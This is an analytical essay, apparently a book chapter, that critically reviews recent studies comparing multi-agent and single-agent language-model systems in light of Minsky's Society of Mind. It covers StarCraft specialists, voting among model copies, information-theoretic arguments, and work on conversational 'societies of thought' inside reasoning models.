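Maruyama and colleagues go further and suggest that self-awareness may arise from interactions like these. The samples are poor evidence for that, because a language model told to write a robot's autobiography will write in the first person whether or not 20 other modules are running. To find out what the modules contributed, the researchers would have to compare the robot's behaviour with that of a robot run by a single model with the same camera images, memories and instructions.

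Another of their robots, Plantbot, would suit a test of central control. It carries a living plant and has a soil sensor that lets it report when the soil is dry. In an early version, a central chat module combined the other modules' output and drove the robot. In the new version, the modules coordinate through shared memory, and the chat module only talks to people. Maruyama and colleagues say this change made the robot more resilient. They could check this by switching off modules in both versions and measuring how well each kept working.

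### Specialists in StarCraft

Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) compared a divided system with an undivided one in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*. Their programs played StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time and can see only part of the map. The researchers sorted records of expert human games into three groups by the kinds of units in the army, such as mostly flying or mostly ground units, and trained one small language model on each group.

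During a game, each of these specialists proposes about three minutes of actions and gives its reasons. A planner running on a larger model looks for agreements and conflicts among the proposals and combines them into one plan. If a large enemy force appears, the planner discards the plan and asks for new proposals.

The table shows the percentage of games each version won against the game's built-in opponent, which gets harder with each level. The single agent had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the three specialists had 1.5 billion each.

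| Version | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no planner | 75 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Single agent with planner | 80 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Specialists by opening moves | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialists by speed of development | 70 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Specialists by type of army | 92 | 84 | 82 | 68 |

At level 7, the best team won 82% of its games, while the single agent with the same planner won 20%. The single agent played only 20 games at each level, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. Size can't explain it either, since the three specialists together were smaller than the single agent. However, the planner received three proposals from the team and only one from the single agent. Sampling three different proposals from the single agent would have made the comparison fairer.

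How the researchers divided the work mattered more than whether they divided it. When each specialist learned from games with similar opening moves, the team did worse than the single agent at every level in the table. Even if useful knowledge forms clusters, as Minsky expected, a designer still has to find them, and dividing the system badly can be worse than leaving it whole.

This society also has a central controller, a planner that makes every final decision, so the result is much stronger evidence for specialised knowledge than for decentralised decision-making. The system made only 11 calls to its models in a 20-minute game, compared with 636 for an earlier program, but that was mainly because it planned minutes ahead instead of choosing each action separately.

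*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites Minsky and proposes something similar on a much larger scale. It describes societies of small expert models, with an orchestrator that sends each part of a question to the right expert. Only the experts a question needs would run, which should save energy. The StarCraft results are encouraging for this plan, but they also suggest that its success would depend heavily on how the designers divide subjects among the experts.

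### Many copies of one small model

The members of a group often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) measured how much these shared mistakes limit the group. A cell is a small language model with a limited memory and a fixed way of exchanging messages. Ferreira kept the cell the same and varied only the number of copies and how they interacted. The smaller of the two cells tested has 1.5 billion parameters, which is simple for a language model but more complex than the agents Minsky had in mind.

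If the errors of *N* voters have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. In one of Ferreira's arithmetic tests the correlation was about 0.63, so 16 copies were worth about 1.5 independent voters, and no number of copies would be worth more than 1.6. Making the model's output more random lowers the correlation but also makes each copy less accurate.

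Real votes were right more often than this formula implies. At the most random setting Ferreira tried, one copy was right 47% of the time, but a large vote was right 63% of the time. A vote among copies that are usually wrong can still pick the right answer because the wrong answers differ from one another. If seven of 16 copies give the right answer and the other nine each give a different wrong one, the right answer gets seven votes and every other answer gets one.

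The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, was somewhat better at arithmetic, but its errors had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the smaller model. A better model can therefore be less suitable for use as several copies. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a designer could reduce the correlation by combining different models.

Ferreira also tested whether agents do better by communicating than by voting. On 60 arithmetic problems, with the same total compute for each method, a vote among 16 copies scored 0.52, while debate, a shared blackboard and a chain of 16 successive revisions each scored 0.50. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from 10 points worse than voting to 7 points better, so the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from communication.

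Communication should have a clear advantage when the clues to a problem don't fit into one cell's memory. No single cell can then solve the problem, and adding votes doesn't help, so the cells have to pass facts to one another. The smaller cell could relay about three facts before its success rate fell below half, while the larger one stayed above half with ten. But even the larger cells didn't solve these problems reliably. Over several rounds, their wordy messages piled up and the answer drifted. Minsky's managers avoid this overload by passing on very little, but these cells would need to learn what to leave out.

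### The case for keeping everything in one context

Newell's lone explorer never has to describe a river to anyone. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave this advantage a mathematical form. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question. Let *C* be the full context of a single agent, which includes the question and all its reasoning so far. Let *M* be the messages that members of a team pass to one another. If the messages depend only on what is in the context, the three form a chain:

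*Y* ↔ *C* ↔ *M*

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that rewriting the context as messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

Suppose the context contains two clues about a block, that it is red and that it is under the arch. If a team member passes on only the colour and there are two red blocks, the next member has to guess and will be right half the time. An agent with the whole context can identify the block.

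Tran and Kiela extend this from information to error rates. An agent with the full context could write itself the same messages any team would send, follow the team's procedure for using them and be right just as often. It might also do better by using what the messages leave out. The lowest possible error rate with the full context is therefore no higher than with the messages alone.

To test whether real models behave this way, Tran and Kiela used questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each question requires several facts in a row, such as where the architect of a city's tallest building was born. They tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the words and pieces of words a model produces while reasoning, excluding the final answer.

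A single agent could use the whole budget itself, while a team had to share it. The five kinds of team worked as follows:

- **Sequential:** A planner divides the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtasks:** Workers answer separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all consider the whole question.
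- **Debate:** Two agents answer independently and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** Several agents answer independently, and a judge chooses one answer.

In the first four, another agent combines the results. The table shows the proportion of correct answers, averaged over all four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
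|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent has the best average at every token budget except the smallest. Its lead over the best team is 3 percentage points at 1,000 tokens and almost nothing at 10,000. "Outperform" in the paper's title is a strong word for a difference of 0.003, but the single agent is still the better choice because it is simpler and usually used fewer tokens.

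Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages. On the MuSiQue questions, which were harder, it scored higher in debate than alone at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 0.470 in debate and 0.419 alone. Tran and Kiela treat two systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, but a difference can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap somewhat, so Gemini, their strongest model, may have gained a little from debate.

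### Why teams won at 100 tokens

With only 100 thinking tokens, most of the teams beat the single agent, and debate beat it by 8 points. Tran and Kiela attribute this to the budget, which they consider too small for any system to reason usefully.

Most of the gap came from the two Gemini models. Debate led by 1 to 4 points with Qwen and DeepSeek, but by 28 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES. Tran and Kiela warn that they could control Gemini's thinking only approximately, and that a team, which calls the model several times, produced more visible reasoning than a single agent under the same nominal limit. This extra reasoning may explain why the teams scored higher.

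They also tested a single agent with extra instructions to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. At 100 tokens it scored 0.337, which closes more than half of the gap to debate. So the results at this lowest budget provide little evidence that dividing a small amount of thinking among several agents helps.

Tran and Kiela also examined individual answers, using MuSiQue and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly alone but not as a sequential team, and 72 correctly as a team but not alone. When only the team failed, its reasoning had usually covered more people and places and drifted from the question. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply, which is the kind of loss the theory predicts. The single agent also left the right answer out of its final reply in nine of the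 72 cases where only the team succeeded.

Both systems answered another 265 of the 1,175 questions correctly. Nobody yet has a judge that can always tell which of the two is right, but with one, the combination would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, because the team found some answers that the single agent missed.

### What the argument assumes

Tran and Kiela's theorem compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages, but real models don't use a context that well. Besides the blind spot for their own errors, they often overlook facts in the middle of long documents. An agent that receives a short, relevant message may therefore do better than one given far more text.

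Tran and Kiela accept this and tested it on Qwen, with 1,000 thinking tokens, by replacing some of the tokens in its context with random ones. The single agent was ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better with 70% replaced. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on related topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Irrelevant material is much more common in practice than random words, so this experiment gives only limited support to using teams for messy documents.

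The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. Suppose the context contains a large number and the question asks for its prime factors. The number already determines its factors, so a message listing them adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it would save the reader a lot of work. Every system in the experiment had a limited budget, so the theorem can't predict which one should do best, and the comparison has to rest on the measurements.

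Finally, the chain holds only if the other agents see nothing new. If two robots stand on opposite sides of a tower and one reports a missing block that the other can't see, the message adds information and the inequality no longer applies. The same is true if one agent reads a file that another hasn't opened. A single agent could walk round the tower or open the file itself, but that takes time, and some things change before it gets there. Tran and Kiela's questions involved only text, with no tools or cameras, so their results don't cover such cases.

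### Central, peer and independent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which agents have to gather information and act. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The nine models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The six task sets ranged from financial research to fixing software.

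The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members never communicate, and a program simply joins their results. A central team has an orchestrator that assigns work and checks it. In a peer team, the members debate one another directly. A mixed team has an orchestrator and some contact between peers. The table gives the proportion of tasks each completed.

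| Organisation | Average of six tests | Financial research | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 0.349 | 0.568 |
| Independent | 0.370 | about 0.55 | 0.170 |
| Central | 0.463 | 0.631 | 0.282 |
| Peer | 0.477 | 0.609 | 0.332 |
| Mixed | 0.452 | 0.604 | 0.346 |

On average, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as the single agent, but the results varied greatly by task. Financial research divides easily because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralized team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

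These results don't favour either central or local control. Peer teams scored 0.477 and central teams 0.463, and each did better on some tasks. In a web-research test, central teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, in all three model families. This fits Minsky's view that a manager need not be more intelligent than the agents below it.

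Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for central teams. These numbers are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity. Kim and colleagues put the increase at about 1.1 to 1.3 times when they counted failed tasks instead. The extra-work estimates also had no significant effect on success in their statistical model once it accounted for other features of the teams.

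There is still good reason to think a central check helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers agents that work on separate parts of a task, where one uncorrected error ruins the result. If four agents each make an error 10% of the time, the team fails about 34% of the time. If an orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 10%, the same as for one agent. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the orchestrator adds none. In this model, a team's failure rate can't exceed one agent's rate multiplied by the number of agents. Kim and colleagues never used more than nine agents, which confirms that their figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates.

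The paper's most reliable finding is that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. The paper puts the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, but there are exceptions in both directions. On office tasks, a peer team did slightly better than the single agent, which already completed 63%. A central team did worse than the single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent completed only 34% of them.

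The systems also used unequal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues gave each one the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. On average, however, central teams had almost the same success rate as the single agent but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. They must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably because of the messages between agents.

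### How teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues classify the failures of teams of language-model agents. They derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of teams at work, then applied these categories to a larger collection of records from seven popular systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this collection contains 1,642 records, which a language model labelled.

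The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists some specific failures. An agent may fail to ask about an ambiguous instruction, withhold information another agent needs, ignore what another agent has told it, or stop before the task is complete.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't stop teams of agents from failing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are sophisticated. Their conclusion is plausible, but a list of failures in teams doesn't show that working in a team caused them. A single agent can also ignore an instruction, stop too early or approve a wrong answer. Only communication failures require more than one agent, and a good team might make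 up for those by avoiding other mistakes.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific failures to how a team of agents is organised. Its agents estimated the probabilities of market outcomes. In one case, peer criticism eliminated a minority view. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident estimate because later agents hadn't checked whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a third, agents that had to reach a consensus settled around a midpoint.

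Minsky's principle of non-compromise would rule out that midpoint. But the average of two probabilities is usually a sensible answer, unlike the average of two places to put a block, so whether compromise is a fault depends on what the agents are deciding. These are also individual cases, so they show how each arrangement can fail but not how often it does.

### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one current model throughout and limit the total number of tokens, including those in messages between agents. It would compare a single agent, a vote among independent attempts, a team with a central coordinator, and a team of peers. Some tasks would fit in one context and others would overflow it. In half of each kind, team members could observe different things at the same time. Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that teams will gain most when tasks overflow the context and members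 observe different things, and least when one agent can easily see everything.

After each run, experimenters could give a new agent everything the team members had seen except their messages to each other. If this agent did better than the team, the messages had lost something important. If it did worse with the same amount of reasoning, dividing the work had helped the models use the information. If teams won only on tasks with too much material for one model's context window, their advantage would shrink as models get better at handling longer contexts.

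A test of Minsky's own idea would also have to gradually weaken the members until none could do any substantial part of the task alone. Ferreira's cells are a start, but even the smaller one can do arithmetic and follow instructions in English. If a group kept working as its members lost these abilities, the organisation would be supplying the intelligence, as Minsky said it should, but if it failed as soon as they could no longer understand the task, most of the intelligence would have come from the language models.

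## Does a single trained model contain a society?

A group of language models may get most of its intelligence from its members, and each member might in turn get its intelligence from a group inside itself that nobody designed. If training can produce such an inner society, the three positions become harder to separate, because one model with one context would also be many agents.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, made this claim about reasoning models, which learn in training to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. (Junsol Kim, the first author, is not the Kim whose group compared central and peer teams.) They name Minsky as one of several thinkers who pictured a mind as a community or a conversation. They define a "society of thought" as text that simulates an exchange between different points of view.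 This definition concerns what a model writes, so evidence that a model produces a society of thought isn't automatically evidence about how the model works inside.

### Counting the behaviours

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. Of those four, DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct has the same one as QwQ. The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in every trace.

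| Behaviour | What Gemini looked for | QwQ's lead over its relative |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | The trace asks something and later answers it | 46 points |
| Perspective shift | The trace moves to a different idea or approach | 38 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | One passage contradicts or corrects another | 29 points |
| Reconciliation | The trace combines views that had seemed opposed | 34 points |

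The last column compares the percentage of traces in which a behaviour appeared more than once, on the same problems and after adjusting for length. R1's percentage was higher than V3's by 35 percentage points for question-answering, 21 for perspective shifts and 19 for reconciliation. The four models without reasoning training rarely showed these behaviours, although they ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. The agreement coefficients ranged from 0.63 for question-answering to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement.

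R1's reasoning also contained more dialogue on harder problems. This could mean that dialogue helps solve them, but harder problems also lead to more failed attempts, which can prompt conversational remarks such as "No, that's wrong".

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that these behaviours, along with social roles such as agreeing and asking for opinions, "together account for the accuracy advantage" of reasoning models. But in their statistical analysis, the behaviours and roles account for only a little over 20% of the advantage, including their indirect effect through habits such as checking and backtracking.

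### How many voices are there?

Gemini also judged how many perspectives each trace contained, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one, described its expertise, and assigned every part of the text to one of them. In a chemistry trace by R1, it found five perspectives. One recalled similar reactions, and another was a "critical verifier" with low agreeableness. On a creative-writing task, it found seven perspectives in R1's trace and only one in V3's. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent review posted online, estimates from the published charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the others 1.4.

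To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four.

This is a good test of whether Gemini can count speakers when there are several. But every debate had at least two, so it doesn't test whether Gemini would answer "one" for a person arguing with herself. For example, one mathematician might write a hopeful guess, an objection and a weary return to the start in the same notebook. The personality scores are weaker still because Kim and colleagues didn't validate them as rigorously, as the online review points out.

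Even if the count is right, the voices are not agents in Minsky's sense. A critical verifier who knows organic chemistry is a whole person, which his ban on intelligent agents was meant to exclude. Such a voice is more like the "sub-persons" of the abandoned 1970s draft.

### Turning up surprise

Counting behaviours can't establish that they cause correct answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened inside a model. They proceeded as follows:

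1. They took DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from R1.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. It provided 32,768 features for one middle layer.
3. For each feature, they collected about 50 passages of ordinary text that activated it, and a language model judged how many of the passages were conversations.
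4. From the features that were active mainly in conversations and near the start of sentences, they chose number 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" and marks surprise or realisation. About 66% of its passages were conversations, which put it in the top 1% of features.
5. While the model worked on a problem, they added this feature to the layer's activity at every step of the writing.

The last step is a simple sum:

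*h′* = *h* + *s* × *d*

Here *h* is the layer's normal activity, *d* is the pattern for the feature, and *s* is the strength of the intervention.

The problems came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, the model got 27.1% right without intervention, 54.8% with a strength of 10, and 23.8% with a strength of −10. All four conversational behaviours became more common at 10 and less common at −10.

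Strengthening any feature might have improved the model's answers, so Kim and colleagues also tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. The conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 points more than the non-conversational ones. That difference is real but small next to the gain of nearly 28 points from feature 30939, so most of that gain seems to come from something more specific than conversation. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a feature counted as conversational if its share of conversations was above average, and feature 30939's share was near the top.

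### More voices or more attempts?

Two of the published traces suggest a simpler explanation. In both, the model must reach 75 using 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without intervention, it writes a short paragraph and breaks the rules by using 2.5, 1.5 and 3. With the surprise feature strengthened, it tries one combination after another, repeatedly writing "Wait", until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) and checks the answer.

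In Countdown, making more attempts raises the chance of success. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of hitting the target, at least one of six would succeed about 26% of the time, and at least one of fifteen about 54%. Kim and colleagues allowed for length when they measured conversational behaviours, but the jump from 27.1% to 54.8% is not adjusted for length, and the traces being compared may differ greatly in length.

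The intervention also made the model check a result against the target an average of 5.8 more times per trace, a larger increase than for any other behaviour they counted. In their statistical model, only about 22% of the gain comes through checking, backtracking and similar strategies, and the rest is a direct effect. This is some evidence that rechecking doesn't explain all of the gain. But a count of checks doesn't measure how many different combinations the model tried, so extra attempts could still be part of the direct effect. As the online review notes, the experiment also can't rule out that some unknown process produces both the conversation and the better reasoning.

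In the *Self-Correction Bench* experiments, adding the word "Wait" removed most of the models' blind spot for their own errors, without a second speaker. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a feature that detects "wait" may look like a feature for reflection. Strengthening it may change how a model writes even if the feature has nothing to do with reflection.

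They tested features that were more active in reasoning than in other text. In the same small DeepSeek model, though at a different layer, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text raised the activity of 77 of the 100 features drawn from one collection of reasoning text and 59 of the 100 from another. They then examined 248 features, across all the models in their main experiments, that had not responded this way. None of these reliably tracked reasoning when a language model reworded the reasoning or wrote other text in the same style.

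Feature 30939 clearly does something useful in Countdown. Ma and colleagues chose their features differently and didn't test it, so their results don't refute the steering experiment, but they do make it risky to infer a feature's function from its label.

The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' finding that steering activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related features, after allowing for length. These categories are very broad. A language model had classified 15,436 of the 32,768 features as expertise-related, including features for programming terms and financial concepts. A trace that covers more topics would activate more of these features even if it contained no more experts.

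### What training adds

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A correct answer counted for 90% of the reward and the right format for 10%, with no reward for conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, while question-answering and conflict became more common. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that approaches competed instead of combining.

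This is good evidence that conversational habits help the model, or at least accompany something that does. It is weaker evidence for separate personas. Gemini had identified two by step 120, and Kim and colleagues interpret the word "we" as a sign of their shared identity, but mathematicians who work alone also write "we".

A further experiment compared training on conversation with training on monologue. Before reinforcement learning, some models were trained on dialogues in which two, three or four characters solved Countdown problems, and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. All the examples reached correct answers. The table shows accuracy during reinforcement learning.

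| Model | Training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

According to the online review, this is the strongest evidence that dialogue itself helps. The review also reports that the Qwen model with no preparation had reached 6% by step 40, so monologues provided most of the head start and dialogues added another 10 points. Kim and colleagues write in their main text that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy, but in a caption that the two versions eventually converge. According to the review, the Qwen models ended almost level, but the Llama models didn't. For Qwen, then, dialogue mainly made learning faster.

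The published samples differ in more than the number of speakers. In the dialogue, the characters reach 20 when they need 32, and one of them writes "Wait, let me recalculate". The monologue reaches 32 directly and verifies it. If the samples are typical, models trained on the dialogues also learned how to recover from a mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* attributed the blind spot to training material with too few corrections, so this difference alone could matter a good deal.

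Dialogues about Countdown also helped a model learn to tell true political headlines from fabricated ones, a very different task. But this model was compared with one that had no preparation, so monologues might have helped as much. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* listed for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 mentions only an improvement over base models. The January abstract also claimed an improvement over monologues, a claim that may have been cut just to save space.

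### Looking for the voices inside

A reasoning trace could read like a conversation even if nothing inside the model corresponded to the speakers. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues object in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* even to calling such text "thoughts", because the word implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take. On that view, the number of voices in a trace is a feature of its writing style.

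Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, searched the internal activity of four models for eight roles they had defined, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and a monitor that tracks progress. These are closer to Minsky's agents than the five chemists are, because each is a job rather than a personality. To find the planner's activity pattern, they had a model answer with instructions to plan and with instructions not to, then subtracted the average activity without planning instructions from the average with them. They then measured how strongly each role's pattern was present at every step of a trace.

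The eight patterns overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent ones, depending on the model. The strongest pattern in a paragraph matched the role expressed in its text only weakly, and in two of the four models, ranking the roles by how common they were did better than using the patterns. The patterns did help predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than random patterns did.

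In a 14-billion-parameter model derived from R1, a strong monitor pattern at the end of a trace was the best sign that the answer was wrong, a result that recalls the B-brain. The pattern may remain strong because the model detected an error it couldn't correct, though a correlation can't establish that. Strengthening or weakening the patterns at chosen points raised accuracy slightly in three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues state that their terms don't imply separate agents or voices.

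These results make it harder to infer from the different voices in a model's text that the model has separate parts, but they don't rule out an inner society. The overlap may come partly from the similar prompts used to extract the patterns, and a society might have members that nobody has thought to look for.

Kim and colleagues write that their "goal is not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. The online review lists three possibilities that fit the evidence: the model may have learned that certain phrases help, it may represent several reasoning characters internally, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Only the second would be a society of the kind the paper's title suggests.

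Even that society would have much in common with Newell's lone explorer. Every voice can use everything the others have written, none has a private memory, and the same network chooses every word. A model that argues with itself in one context shows that a single explorer can benefit from considering several points of view, but not that the explorer is made up of several explorers.

### From inner voices to institutions

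*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026) builds a much broader argument on the study, which James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote. It predicts that the next great increase in intelligence will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, rather than from one mind that keeps improving itself. It argues that earlier leaps also came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could help run a grain-accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy.

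The grain-accounting system is a good example of an agency, but it doesn't explain where the scribe's abilities to read, count and follow instructions come from. The history shows only that organisation can increase intelligence, not that a single powerful system is impossible.

Evans and colleagues want designers to replace the single conversation in today's reasoning models with several parallel ones and to give the participants different roles. An agent with a hard problem could create an inner society, and any member that got stuck could create another society below it. Unlike Minsky's agents, the members at every level would be capable reasoners.

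They also propose "institutional alignment", which means controlling AI agents through roles, rules and mutual checks, much as a court relies on the roles of judge, attorney and jury regardless of who fills them. They contrast this with training a model on human feedback, which they compare to a parent correcting a child and believe cannot be extended to billions of agents. Under institutional alignment, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, for example. People would remain part of these institutions.

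The essay states that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models, whereas the study attributed about a fifth of that advantage to social behaviours. The proposal for institutions doesn't need the essay's stronger claim, because an auditor can catch a discriminatory hiring program whether or not either of them contains a debate.

### Taking the voices away

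The easiest useful experiment would repeat the steering test with traces of equal length. Whenever the unsteered model stopped early, the experimenters could add "Wait" and let it continue until its trace was as long as the steered model's. If it then solved as many Countdown problems as the steered model, the surprise feature would be helping by making the model reason longer. If the steered model still did better, they could check whether it tried more varied combinations or only checked them more carefully.

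The training experiment needs a third set of examples, the same length as the dialogues, in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes as the characters. If dialogues still led to faster learning, their social form would be part of the reason. As a similar control, the judge should count the voices in a mix of debates and transcripts of people thinking aloud alone, without being told which is which.

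To test whether the voices are separate inside the model, researchers would have to find the parts that produce one of them, such as the critical verifier, and switch those parts off. If the voices are separate, the verifier's objections should disappear while the other contributions continue, and switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts should not have the same effect. To support Minsky's theory, researchers would then have to take the verifier apart and find that none of its pieces could verify anything alone.
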